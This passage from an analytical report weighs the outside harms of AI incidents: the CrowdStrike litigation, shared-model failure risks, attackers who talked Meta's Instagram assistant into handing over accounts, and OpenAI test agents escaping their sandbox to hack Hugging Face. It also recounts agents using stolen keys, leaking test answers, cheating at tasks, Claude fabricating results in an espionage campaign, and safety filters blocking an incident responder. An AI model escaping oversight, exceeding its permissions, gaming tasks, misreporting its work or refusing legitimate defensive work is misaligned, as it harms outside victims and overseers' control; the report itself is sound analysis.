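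Delta and CrowdStrike sued each other in October 2024. Contracts for security software usually exclude or cap damages of this kind, the security executive Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management. According to Gizmodo, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to recover single-digit millions of dollars at most, less than 2% of its claim. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, because courts often refuse to let a contract limit liability for it.

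In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed the gross negligence claim to proceed, along with a claim that CrowdStrike had entered Delta's computers without permission. News reports disagreed about who had won. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* said that most of the case survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed that Ellerbe had narrowed the fraud claim and that Delta had already dropped two others. The first account is more accurate because the claims that could avoid the cap survived, though the ruling decided only that Delta may try to prove them. CrowdStrike's financial disclosures still listed the lawsuit under *Commitments and Contingencies* in June 2026.

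In June 2025 a federal court dismissed a class action by travellers against CrowdStrike, whose update had crashed Delta's computers. According to CrowdStrike, the court ruled that a federal law on airline services overrides such claims under state law, even when the defendant is not an airline. Passengers can still pursue Delta over refunds, and in January 2026 a judge revived some of their other claims and blocked the rest (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Stranded travellers may therefore have a claim against the airline but not against CrowdStrike.

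### When many organisations rely on the same few models

Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together. An organisation that looks only at its own record can easily miss the danger, because nothing there will look unusual.

Suppose a region has ten hospitals, and each loses its AI system on one day in 100. When one or two hospitals lose their systems, the others can take their patients, but they can't cope when three or more do. If every hospital has a different supplier and the failures are unrelated, three or more will fail together on about one day in 8,800, or once in 24 years. If all ten use the same supplier, each hospital still loses its system on one day in 100, but they all lose it on the same days, three or four times a year.

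There is still a good argument for sharing a supplier, because a large AI developer can afford better security and more spare computers than ten small ones. Suppose the shared system fails on only one day in 1,000. Each hospital then has a tenth as many bad days, which benefits patients, but the region has a day with all ten hospitals in trouble about every three years instead of once in 24 years. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much worse the shared day is, and the San Diego figures suggest that it could be very bad for people who need emergency care.

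AI products can hide this kind of dependence. A hospital might buy its scan-sorting tool from one firm and its note-taking tool from another without knowing that both use the same model. Shared components create the same problem. Some firms depended on the LiteLLM library even though they had never chosen to install it. Market shares alone don't show how serious the dependence is, because that also depends on how the model is used. A day-long outage would do far less harm to a company that uses a model to draft marketing emails than to an ambulance service that uses one to rank calls.

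NIST warned that a shared model can also spread a security flaw. Hidden instructions that mislead one assistant may work on other products built on the same model until the developer fixes the flaw, though the developer may be able to fix it for everyone at once.

### What an AI breach would need to do comparable damage

An AI outage would cause widespread harm to the public only if it stopped urgent work at many organisations that had no other way of doing it. A hospital whose doctors still read every scan loses some time when its AI fails. If it has cut the number of doctors because the AI reads the routine scans, it can't quickly replace them. The risk therefore grows as organisations give up their old methods, even if the AI doesn't become less reliable.

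The outage would also have to last. The comparison with CrowdStrike may exaggerate how long it would last, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it there, without sending anyone to millions of machines. But a breach can keep a system offline after the technical fault is fixed, while people work out whether it is safe. After the Drift thefts, the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft stayed closed for 18 days. The public could manage without a sales chatbot, but an 18-day outage of a system that hospitals needed would be far longer than most hospitals' outages in July 2024.

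Tampering could harm the public while a service keeps running, but only if people act on the model's answers without checking them and the tampering stays hidden. If each of the 759 hospitals that Tully and colleagues identified used the tampered scan-sorting model described earlier on 500 scans a day, the model would misplace about 228,000 scans in 60 days. Most of those patients would probably come to no harm, because a doctor would still reach their scan in time. To find the others, the hospitals would have to go back through nearly 23 million scans.

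## When AI agents act against people outside the company that runs them

So far, harm has reached people through a system that they, or an organisation they dealt with, had chosen to use. An AI agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with it, because it can log in to accounts and run commands on other people's computers. Sometimes an attacker hijacks the agent and uses the powers its owner gave it. In other cases, the agent exceeds its limits without being attacked, while working on a task its operator set.

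### The hijacked Instagram assistant

An attacker who can talk to a model directly may be able to misuse it just by typing a request that the operator would forbid, if the model complies. The attacker does not have to hide a prompt injection in a web page or document.

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Its functions included helping people who could not log in. Attackers discovered they could ask it to link their own email address to somebody else's Instagram account, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. They then used a password reset link to take over the account.

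The attacks began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in its filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). That is a maximum, because some of the people who reset a password through the assistant may have been the real owners. The attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password.

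Most of the victims were ordinary users, but the attackers also took the accounts of the retailer Sephora, the Obama White House and John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They put some accounts up for sale and posted pro-Iranian messages on others, according to incident records that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites. The security researcher Jane Wong, a former Meta employee, told reporters that someone had changed her password and that the app kept logging her out, according to CPO Magazine. People who had never used the assistant may also have lost some privacy, because a hijacked account contains other people's private messages, but Meta does not know what the attackers read.

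Meta and outside commentators explain the failure differently. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska, Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in separate code had let the system send reset links to addresses that did not belong to the account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats the case as a prompt injection. Under either explanation, the attack would have failed if the software that sent the links had refused unfamiliar addresses. But Meta plays down the assistant's part, since the assistant let any stranger reach the faulty code by asking in plain language. Meta had already listed prompt injection among the risks of its AI products in its January annual report.

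Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the attacks, and it also cancelled the outstanding reset links. A spokesman then said the problem was fixed, but more users reported the next day that they had lost their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some of those users may have been noticing an earlier theft, but members of the hackers' chat groups claimed that the method still worked.

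### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents running in a test at OpenAI broke into its systems without instructions from an attacker.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the exercises. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on its GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

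The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI staff see an agent using the internet without permission. Agents use six exposed keys belonging to Hugging Face users. |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue. |
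| 5 July | OpenAI staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security tests. |
| 9 July | Agents take the first recorded action of the attack. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its data. |
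| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare stolen keys and connect the two investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour, day and night, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. A human intruder might have given up after so many failures, but the agents lost very little with each one.

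According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website, gained administrator-level access to a group of the company's computers, and downloaded four private collections of its program code. They also collected keys to its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cites Hugging Face's reports that the agents read a single file holding 136 keys and that security controls blocked 84 other operations against the company's stores of keys.

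The agents reached far less of the customers' material than of Hugging Face's own system. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, whose names and contents suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar set of exercises called CyberGym. The only other customer records they read were technical details of searches. The count of five datasets is therefore a fairly good measure of the harm to customers, but not of how much of Hugging Face's own system the agents reached.

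The owners of those datasets may have lost useful tests as well as privacy. According to OpenAI, agents copied one private CyberGym archive and put it, encrypted and in five pieces, in a public part of Hugging Face's site. They also took a much larger CyberGym file from a user's account. A test is much less useful once its answers have leaked, because a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

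The damage could have spread much further, because many programmers build on the models and software packages that Hugging Face distributes. On 13 July the agents altered one of its private code collections and proposed a change to the code, but nobody accepted it and it never reached a released product. Hugging Face checked its public models, datasets and packages and found no tampering. If the agents had planted something in a package, the breach could have spread from one firm to the next, as the LiteLLM attack did.

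The agents do not seem to have been trying to destroy anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent the company's cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. During the attack, however, Hugging Face's staff had to assume that an intruder with administrator access might delete or change anything.

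### The users whose keys the agents borrowed

Some outsiders became part of the attack because they had been careless with their credentials. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and passed them on to other agents. The agents did not have to break in to get the credentials, but they used the accounts without permission, and the agents' early activity would have appeared to come from those users.

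The agents also used four accounts at four other online services, according to Forlini. OpenAI gives details of two cases. At a service it calls "Organization 1", the agents used a customer's account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen keys and other material. OpenAI has found no sign that the agents got beyond that account. At the cloud company Modal, the agents took over a program that a customer had left open to the internet and launched the attack on Hugging Face from there. Modal says that nobody compromised its own platform.

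On 16 July Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts as a precaution, because it had not yet worked out whose data the attack had affected. It promised to contact affected customers and partners directly.

These victims had less chance to protect themselves than the firms in the supply-chain attacks. A Drift customer could have given the chat agent less access, or not bought it. Hugging Face had not bought or installed the agents that attacked it, and nobody had told it about the test, so it could only make its own systems harder to enter.

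### When OpenAI found out

California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping.

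OpenAI describes a longer sequence. Its monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, when OpenAI had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face keys among the agents' stored files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also seen the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives nearly the same order of events, but dates OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face to 16 July instead of 17 July.

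These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI had to discover both that its agents had got out and that they had attacked Hugging Face. California is right that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's information to discover the attack, but the complaint's short version omits the alert that led OpenAI to ask. By the time the two companies made the connection, the attack had been over for a week.

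OpenAI's own report supports the state's allegation that there were earlier signs of the escape. In May, staff saw an agent using the internet without permission. In June they let a test continue after an alert, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted its security tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the importance of the agents' behaviour at the time, and concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

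Because of the delay, Hugging Face had to deal with an attacker it could not identify. It detected the intrusion, removed the agents, reported a crime to the police and warned the public before OpenAI knew that its test was the source. If OpenAI had known on 11 July, it could have stopped the test, and Hugging Face might have had two fewer days of damage to investigate.

### Safety filters that stopped the victim

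Hugging Face needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events quickly, so it turned to AI models. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting the attacker's real commands and malicious code. The filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", Hugging Face wrote. It later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work, according to Forlini.

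Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own computers, which also meant it did not have to send the stolen keys in those records to another firm. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It has not said how long the refusals held it up, so they may have delayed the investigation only slightly.

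Hugging Face works with AI models and had the computers and staff to run a large one at short notice. A hospital or town council would probably have had to hire someone to do this. Hugging Face therefore advises organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Removing the filters for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would not work, because an attacker can make the same claim. Developers can instead vet organisations and give approved ones fuller access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A programme like this helps a victim most if it joined before the attack, but many organisations will not expect to need it. Hugging Face complains that the filters restricted its investigators while no usage policy restricted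 the attacker, though it does not oppose safety measures on commercial models.

### What OpenAI found when it looked further

The Hugging Face investigation led OpenAI to search its records for other cases. By 2 October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data.

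The known cases range from serious intrusions to unwanted messages, so the agents did not necessarily break into all 100 organisations. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others.

| Who was on the receiving end | What the agents did | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusions and leaks** | | |
| Hugging Face | Entered its systems and opened five customer datasets | Both companies |
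| Customers of four other services | Used their accounts | OpenAI |
| Australian government health data portal | Broke in | Australia's prime minister, after a notice from OpenAI |
| ChatGPT users | Posted 53 of their images online | OpenAI |
| Employees of other organisations | Reached names, birth dates and addresses | California's allegation |
| **Attempts and lesser cases** | | |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Got past controls meant to keep bots out | Transluce, a research nonprofit |
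| US Department of Education | Tried and failed to hack a civil rights website | Transluce |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau | Took information from their websites, with no breach found | OpenAI |
| A mostly defunct German wiki | Used it to swap tips on cheating at tasks | Outside investigators |

Most of these cases come from *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). The allegation about employee records appears in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is among the most worrying for individuals, because those details help fraudsters impersonate people, but also among the least certain, because the state has not yet had to prove it in court.

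The Australian case shows how long an outsider can remain unaware of a break-in. The agents entered the health portal in June, and OpenAI discovered this in August. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the break-in, by emailing a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable.

The 53 leaked images came from ChatGPT users whose data OpenAI was using to train its models. OpenAI trains on consumers' data unless they opt out, after removing names and contact details. The agents could see the images during their work and posted them on other websites. By late September, OpenAI had got most of them taken down. It would not say whether they showed real people. Removing names leaves any faces visible and makes the images' owners harder to trace, so OpenAI may find it difficult to warn the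 people whose images leaked.

The published totals are hard to compare. Seetharaman and colleagues counted more than 15 disclosed incidents by late September, while a person briefed on OpenAI's review said the company had found about two dozen by mid-September. California says OpenAI later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have harmed nobody outside the company, while a single incident can affect several organisations. The totals may keep rising, because OpenAI expected its review to take months.

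According to Seetharaman and colleagues, independent researchers uncovered many of these incidents, and in several cases the agents' behaviour went unnoticed for months. OpenAI denies an earlier Reuters report that its lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face breach.

### Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Other developers found similar behaviour once they looked for it. On 6 August, Meta said that one of its models had gone onto the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Anthropic had already described cases in which its models went beyond their instructions to get online, and Google later reported similar behaviour.

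The developers have published much less about these cases than OpenAI has about Hugging Face, too little to compare how much harm each company's agents have done. According to Seetharaman and colleagues, all three companies found the behaviour through searches prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Their ordinary monitoring had apparently missed it or failed to show how serious it was, so other developers that have not searched may have similar cases.

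### What the victims had to do, and who paid

Hugging Face has not published the cost of its response, but it has described what it did. Its staff worked around the clock and hired outside forensic specialists. They rebuilt the damaged computers, replaced the keys the agents had taken, and began replacing others as a precaution. They also changed the alarm system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response had been slower over the weekend of the attack. The company apologised for "any disruption" but did not say how long any service was unavailable.

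OpenAI had large costs too, and about 100 people had some part in its investigation of the attack. Those costs are not external harm, because OpenAI ran the agents. The time Hugging Face's users spent replacing tokens and checking their accounts is external harm unless someone pays them for it, and so is the work of the other organisations OpenAI notified. If 100 organisations each spent 40 hours working out what a notice meant for them, the total would be 4,000 hours, or more than two years of work for one person.

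The incident also took up users' time, because Meta made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose a new password. If this took each of the 20,225 people half an hour, they spent about 10,000 hours in total, roughly what six people work in a year. Few of them would think half an hour worth a legal claim, even though the total is large. Anyone who went without a business account for several days could have lost much more. Meta began telling users about the incident on 19 June, and its filing in Maine shows that it did not offer them identity theft protection.

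As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not paid compensation to Hugging Face, its users or the owners of the other accounts. Its known help to Hugging Face consists of information and access to less restricted models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That may make a lawsuit by Hugging Face less likely, but it does not reduce Hugging Face's costs. California has asked a court to make OpenAI restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

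## When a model or its abilities fall into other hands

OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its test, if it had known about the attack. A developer can't stop an attack this way once someone has stolen a copy of the model's weights. The thief can run the copy on other computers and use it against people who have never dealt with the developer.

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its own copy and can keep selling the model. Its main loss is a trade secret. A rival may learn how the model works or offer a similar one at a lower price, and the developer then loses some revenue until newer models replace the stolen one.

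The thief's victims can lose much more than the developer. Suppose a theft costs the developer $50 million in sales, and the thief uses the copy to break into 200 companies that lose $1 million each. Of the $250 million total loss, 80% falls on companies that had no say in how the developer guarded the weights. These figures are invented, and the real split would depend on the thief's goal. A rival that only wants to sell a similar product mostly harms the developer, while a criminal gang or a spy agency mostly harms other people.

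### What a thief gains and what the developer can stop

Most leading developers keep their models' weights private and "host" the models, meaning they run them on computers they control and customers send questions over the internet. Developers can then watch for dangerous use, improve safeguards, close accounts and withdraw a model.

None of these controls work on a copy that somebody else runs. The same problem arises with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that developers permanently lose these controls when they release the weights. A model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in the copy, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

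A thief still has to pay for powerful computers, though the cost may not be much of an obstacle. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices.

Someone who steals a customer's password or key, or gets around a hosted model's safeguards, gains much less than someone who steals the model, because the model stays with the developer.

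| What the attacker has | What the developer can see | What the developer can end, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Nothing | Nothing, unless the police find and seize every copy |
| Stolen access to a hosted model | All use of the account | All further use, as soon as it discovers the theft |
| A way round a hosted model's safeguards | All use of the account | The account at once, but the weakness only when it has a repair |

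Withdrawing a hosted model can hurt outsiders. In June 2026 a government order took some of Anthropic's Claude models offline over a flaw in their safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models could do the same things without anyone defeating a safeguard, according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Companies that were using the models to find flaws in their own software lost a defensive tool while the models were offline.

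### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers can do a lot of harm without stealing a model's weights, as a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 shows. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got past Claude's safeguards by misleading the model about the purpose of the work, so the group breached Claude as well as the organisations it attacked.

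The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers broke into about one target in six.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The operators had to check its reports, which slowed them down.

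Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. Closing the accounts could not remove intruders from victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to those networks for longer operations, so victims may have been dealing with the intrusion long after Anthropic closed the last account.

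Anthropic has not named the victims or said how much they lost. It does describe an attack on one technology company, in which the attackers had Claude extract data and identify proprietary information. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it had responded well. Anthropic also sees only how its own models are used, so it could not tell whether the group continued with other models.

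### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos, and who got in anyway

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, describes Mythos as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability before long, so it first gave Mythos to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find flaws in important software before attackers did.

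A few people in a private online chat group were using Mythos on the day it was announced, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If the hackers got that information in the March breach, the poisoned LiteLLM library indirectly helped the group reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

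The evidence that the group had access is good, because it included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The evidence about what the group did with that access is weaker. An anonymous source said the group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, and nobody has publicly reported an attack.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that the problem had spread further. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. It does not appear to have answered those questions publicly since. The group still had access when the story broke, so the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks.

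The reports describe people using a hosted model, not copying its weights, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline uses the word "leak". Anthropic could still cut off their access.

Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as a way to manage misuse by keeping the model inside secure partner and vendor systems, but the intruders came in through a vendor. About 40 companies had authorised access. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of their staff could probably use the model, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner also believed that China must already have obtained Mythos, but this was a guess based on how easily the chat group had done so, and no public evidence supports it.

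### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights appears to be public as of early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a government that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. Even a developer that discovered a theft might not have to report it under California's rule, which applies only if someone dies or is injured.

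Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer asks another developer's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The original developer can block further questions once it notices the pattern, but it cannot control the model its rival has already trained.

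### How far behind the free models are

A theft matters less if anyone can download a nearly equal model for free. The thief gains only the stolen model's lead over the best open-weight model, for as long as that lead lasts. By June, Uren (2026) had concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the debate over restricting Mythos was no longer worth having.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the overall gap between open-weight models and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a broad set of tests and found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on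 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

The gap seems wider in cybersecurity, the ability most useful to a thief who wants to break into computers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

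The October and December figures describe different models on different dates, so they do not prove that cybersecurity lags further behind than other abilities. Results for a single model are better evidence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well in three new simulated attacks on computer networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. On Raschka's broader measure, Kimi was only about two months behind on the day of its release.

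The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which may make some open-weight models look more capable than they are.

The gap also has not moved steadily in one direction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. The open-weight model that did best in AISI's July tests was GLM-5.2. Both AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, although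 AISI found it further behind in longer simulated attacks.

### How long a theft would add to the danger

A thief has an advantage only until a free model catches up, so the date of the theft matters a great deal. The table covers thefts at different times, assuming that free models lag by either 3 months or 6.5 months (the middle of Epoch AI's range).

| When the thief copies the weights | Advantage with a 3-month gap | Advantage with a 6.5-month gap |
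|---|---|---|
| Two months before the model's release | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Two months after release | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| Six months after release | None | Half a month |

The published estimates are least informative about unreleased models, which would give a thief the largest advantage. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who takes a model that its developer never plans to release could stay ahead even longer.

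The harm depends on how much damage the thief does each month as well as how long the advantage lasts. Suppose the stolen model allows ten more successful break-ins a month than the best free one, each costing the victim $2 million. A 3-month advantage would lead to 30 extra break-ins and $60 million in losses, and a 6.5-month advantage to 65 break-ins and $130 million. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, and it could be close to zero if free models are already good enough for most crimes. The victims' losses also remain after free models catch up, since nobody can take back stolen secrets.

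Attackers can already get a model that seldom refuses by downloading a free one. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, but SaferAI's result for the earlier model is consistent with this finding. A thief would therefore gain mainly from the stolen model's greater ability, and only a little from removing its safeguards.

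### What defenders can do in those months

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Project Glasswing gives some idea of what they can do with it. Participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September that attackers by then had similarly capable models, so the head start lasted five to six months. By Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker than Mythos Preview in October, so the advantage may have lasted a little longer.

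If someone had stolen the weights of Mythos in April, they could have searched the same software while those flaws were still unpatched. Such a theft can do more harm than an open release of an equally capable model. An open release gives defenders the model on the same day as attackers, but after a theft only the thief and anyone they share it with can use it.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users' computers. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A few months may therefore be long enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but too short for a hospital that has to test every change before installing it.

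That same month, a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and reconsidered his earlier views on open models. He thought the strain on security teams might be a sign of the system working, as more people joined the effort to repair the software that the internet runs on, and he did not take the disclosures as proof that the defence had failed.

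## How a breach damages trust, and how far the damage spreads

A breach can also harm organisations that no attacker or agent has touched. A clinic that reads about the attack on Hugging Face might put off buying an AI product from an unrelated company. The company then loses a sale, and the clinic may go without a useful tool. Such losses are hard to measure, partly because people use the word "trust" for several different things.

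### Opinions, use and supplier contracts

What people tell pollsters about AI can differ a great deal from what they do. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 45% of Americans viewed AI unfavourably in early October, and that 35% of this group, or about one American in six, still used it.

People may also keep using a tool whose faults they have noticed. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that this share has risen since 2025, even though 57% of those who get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. These users may check the answers that matter to them, or think a quick answer is worth the occasional mistake.

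A company deciding whether to keep a supplier usually knows more about it than someone answering a poll, because the company can ask for a security review. But leaving can mean rebuilding software and retraining staff, so a company may stay with a supplier it no longer trusts. Companies can also respond differently to the same breach. After Mercor's breach, Meta stopped working with it, while Mercor says other leading developers gave it more work.

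### How a careful firm can lose customers

Spillover is a change in how people treat one firm because of something that happened at another. After a breach, some customers decide that all products of that kind are unsafe and stop using them, which hurts every firm that sells them. Others switch from the breached firm to a competitor that looks safer. Rivals are worse off overall only if they lose more customers than they gain.

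A breach at one AI firm can leave its rivals with fewer customers, even if some of the breached firm's customers switch to them. Suppose ten AI firms have a million customers each, and one suffers a breach. Across the whole market, 2% of customers stop using AI products, and another 3% of the breached firm's customers switch to its rivals. The breached firm loses 50,000 customers. The other nine lose 180,000 and gain 30,000, for a combined net loss of 150,000, three times the breached firm's loss. If only one customer in 300 gave up AI products, the nine rivals would gain as many customers as they lost.

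These rivals are outsiders to the breach, and they can lose business even if they spent heavily on their own security. But the example depends almost entirely on how many people blame the whole industry, and there is no good measurement of that for an AI breach. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of AI failure and from ordinary data breaches.

### Experiments on blaming one AI for another's failure

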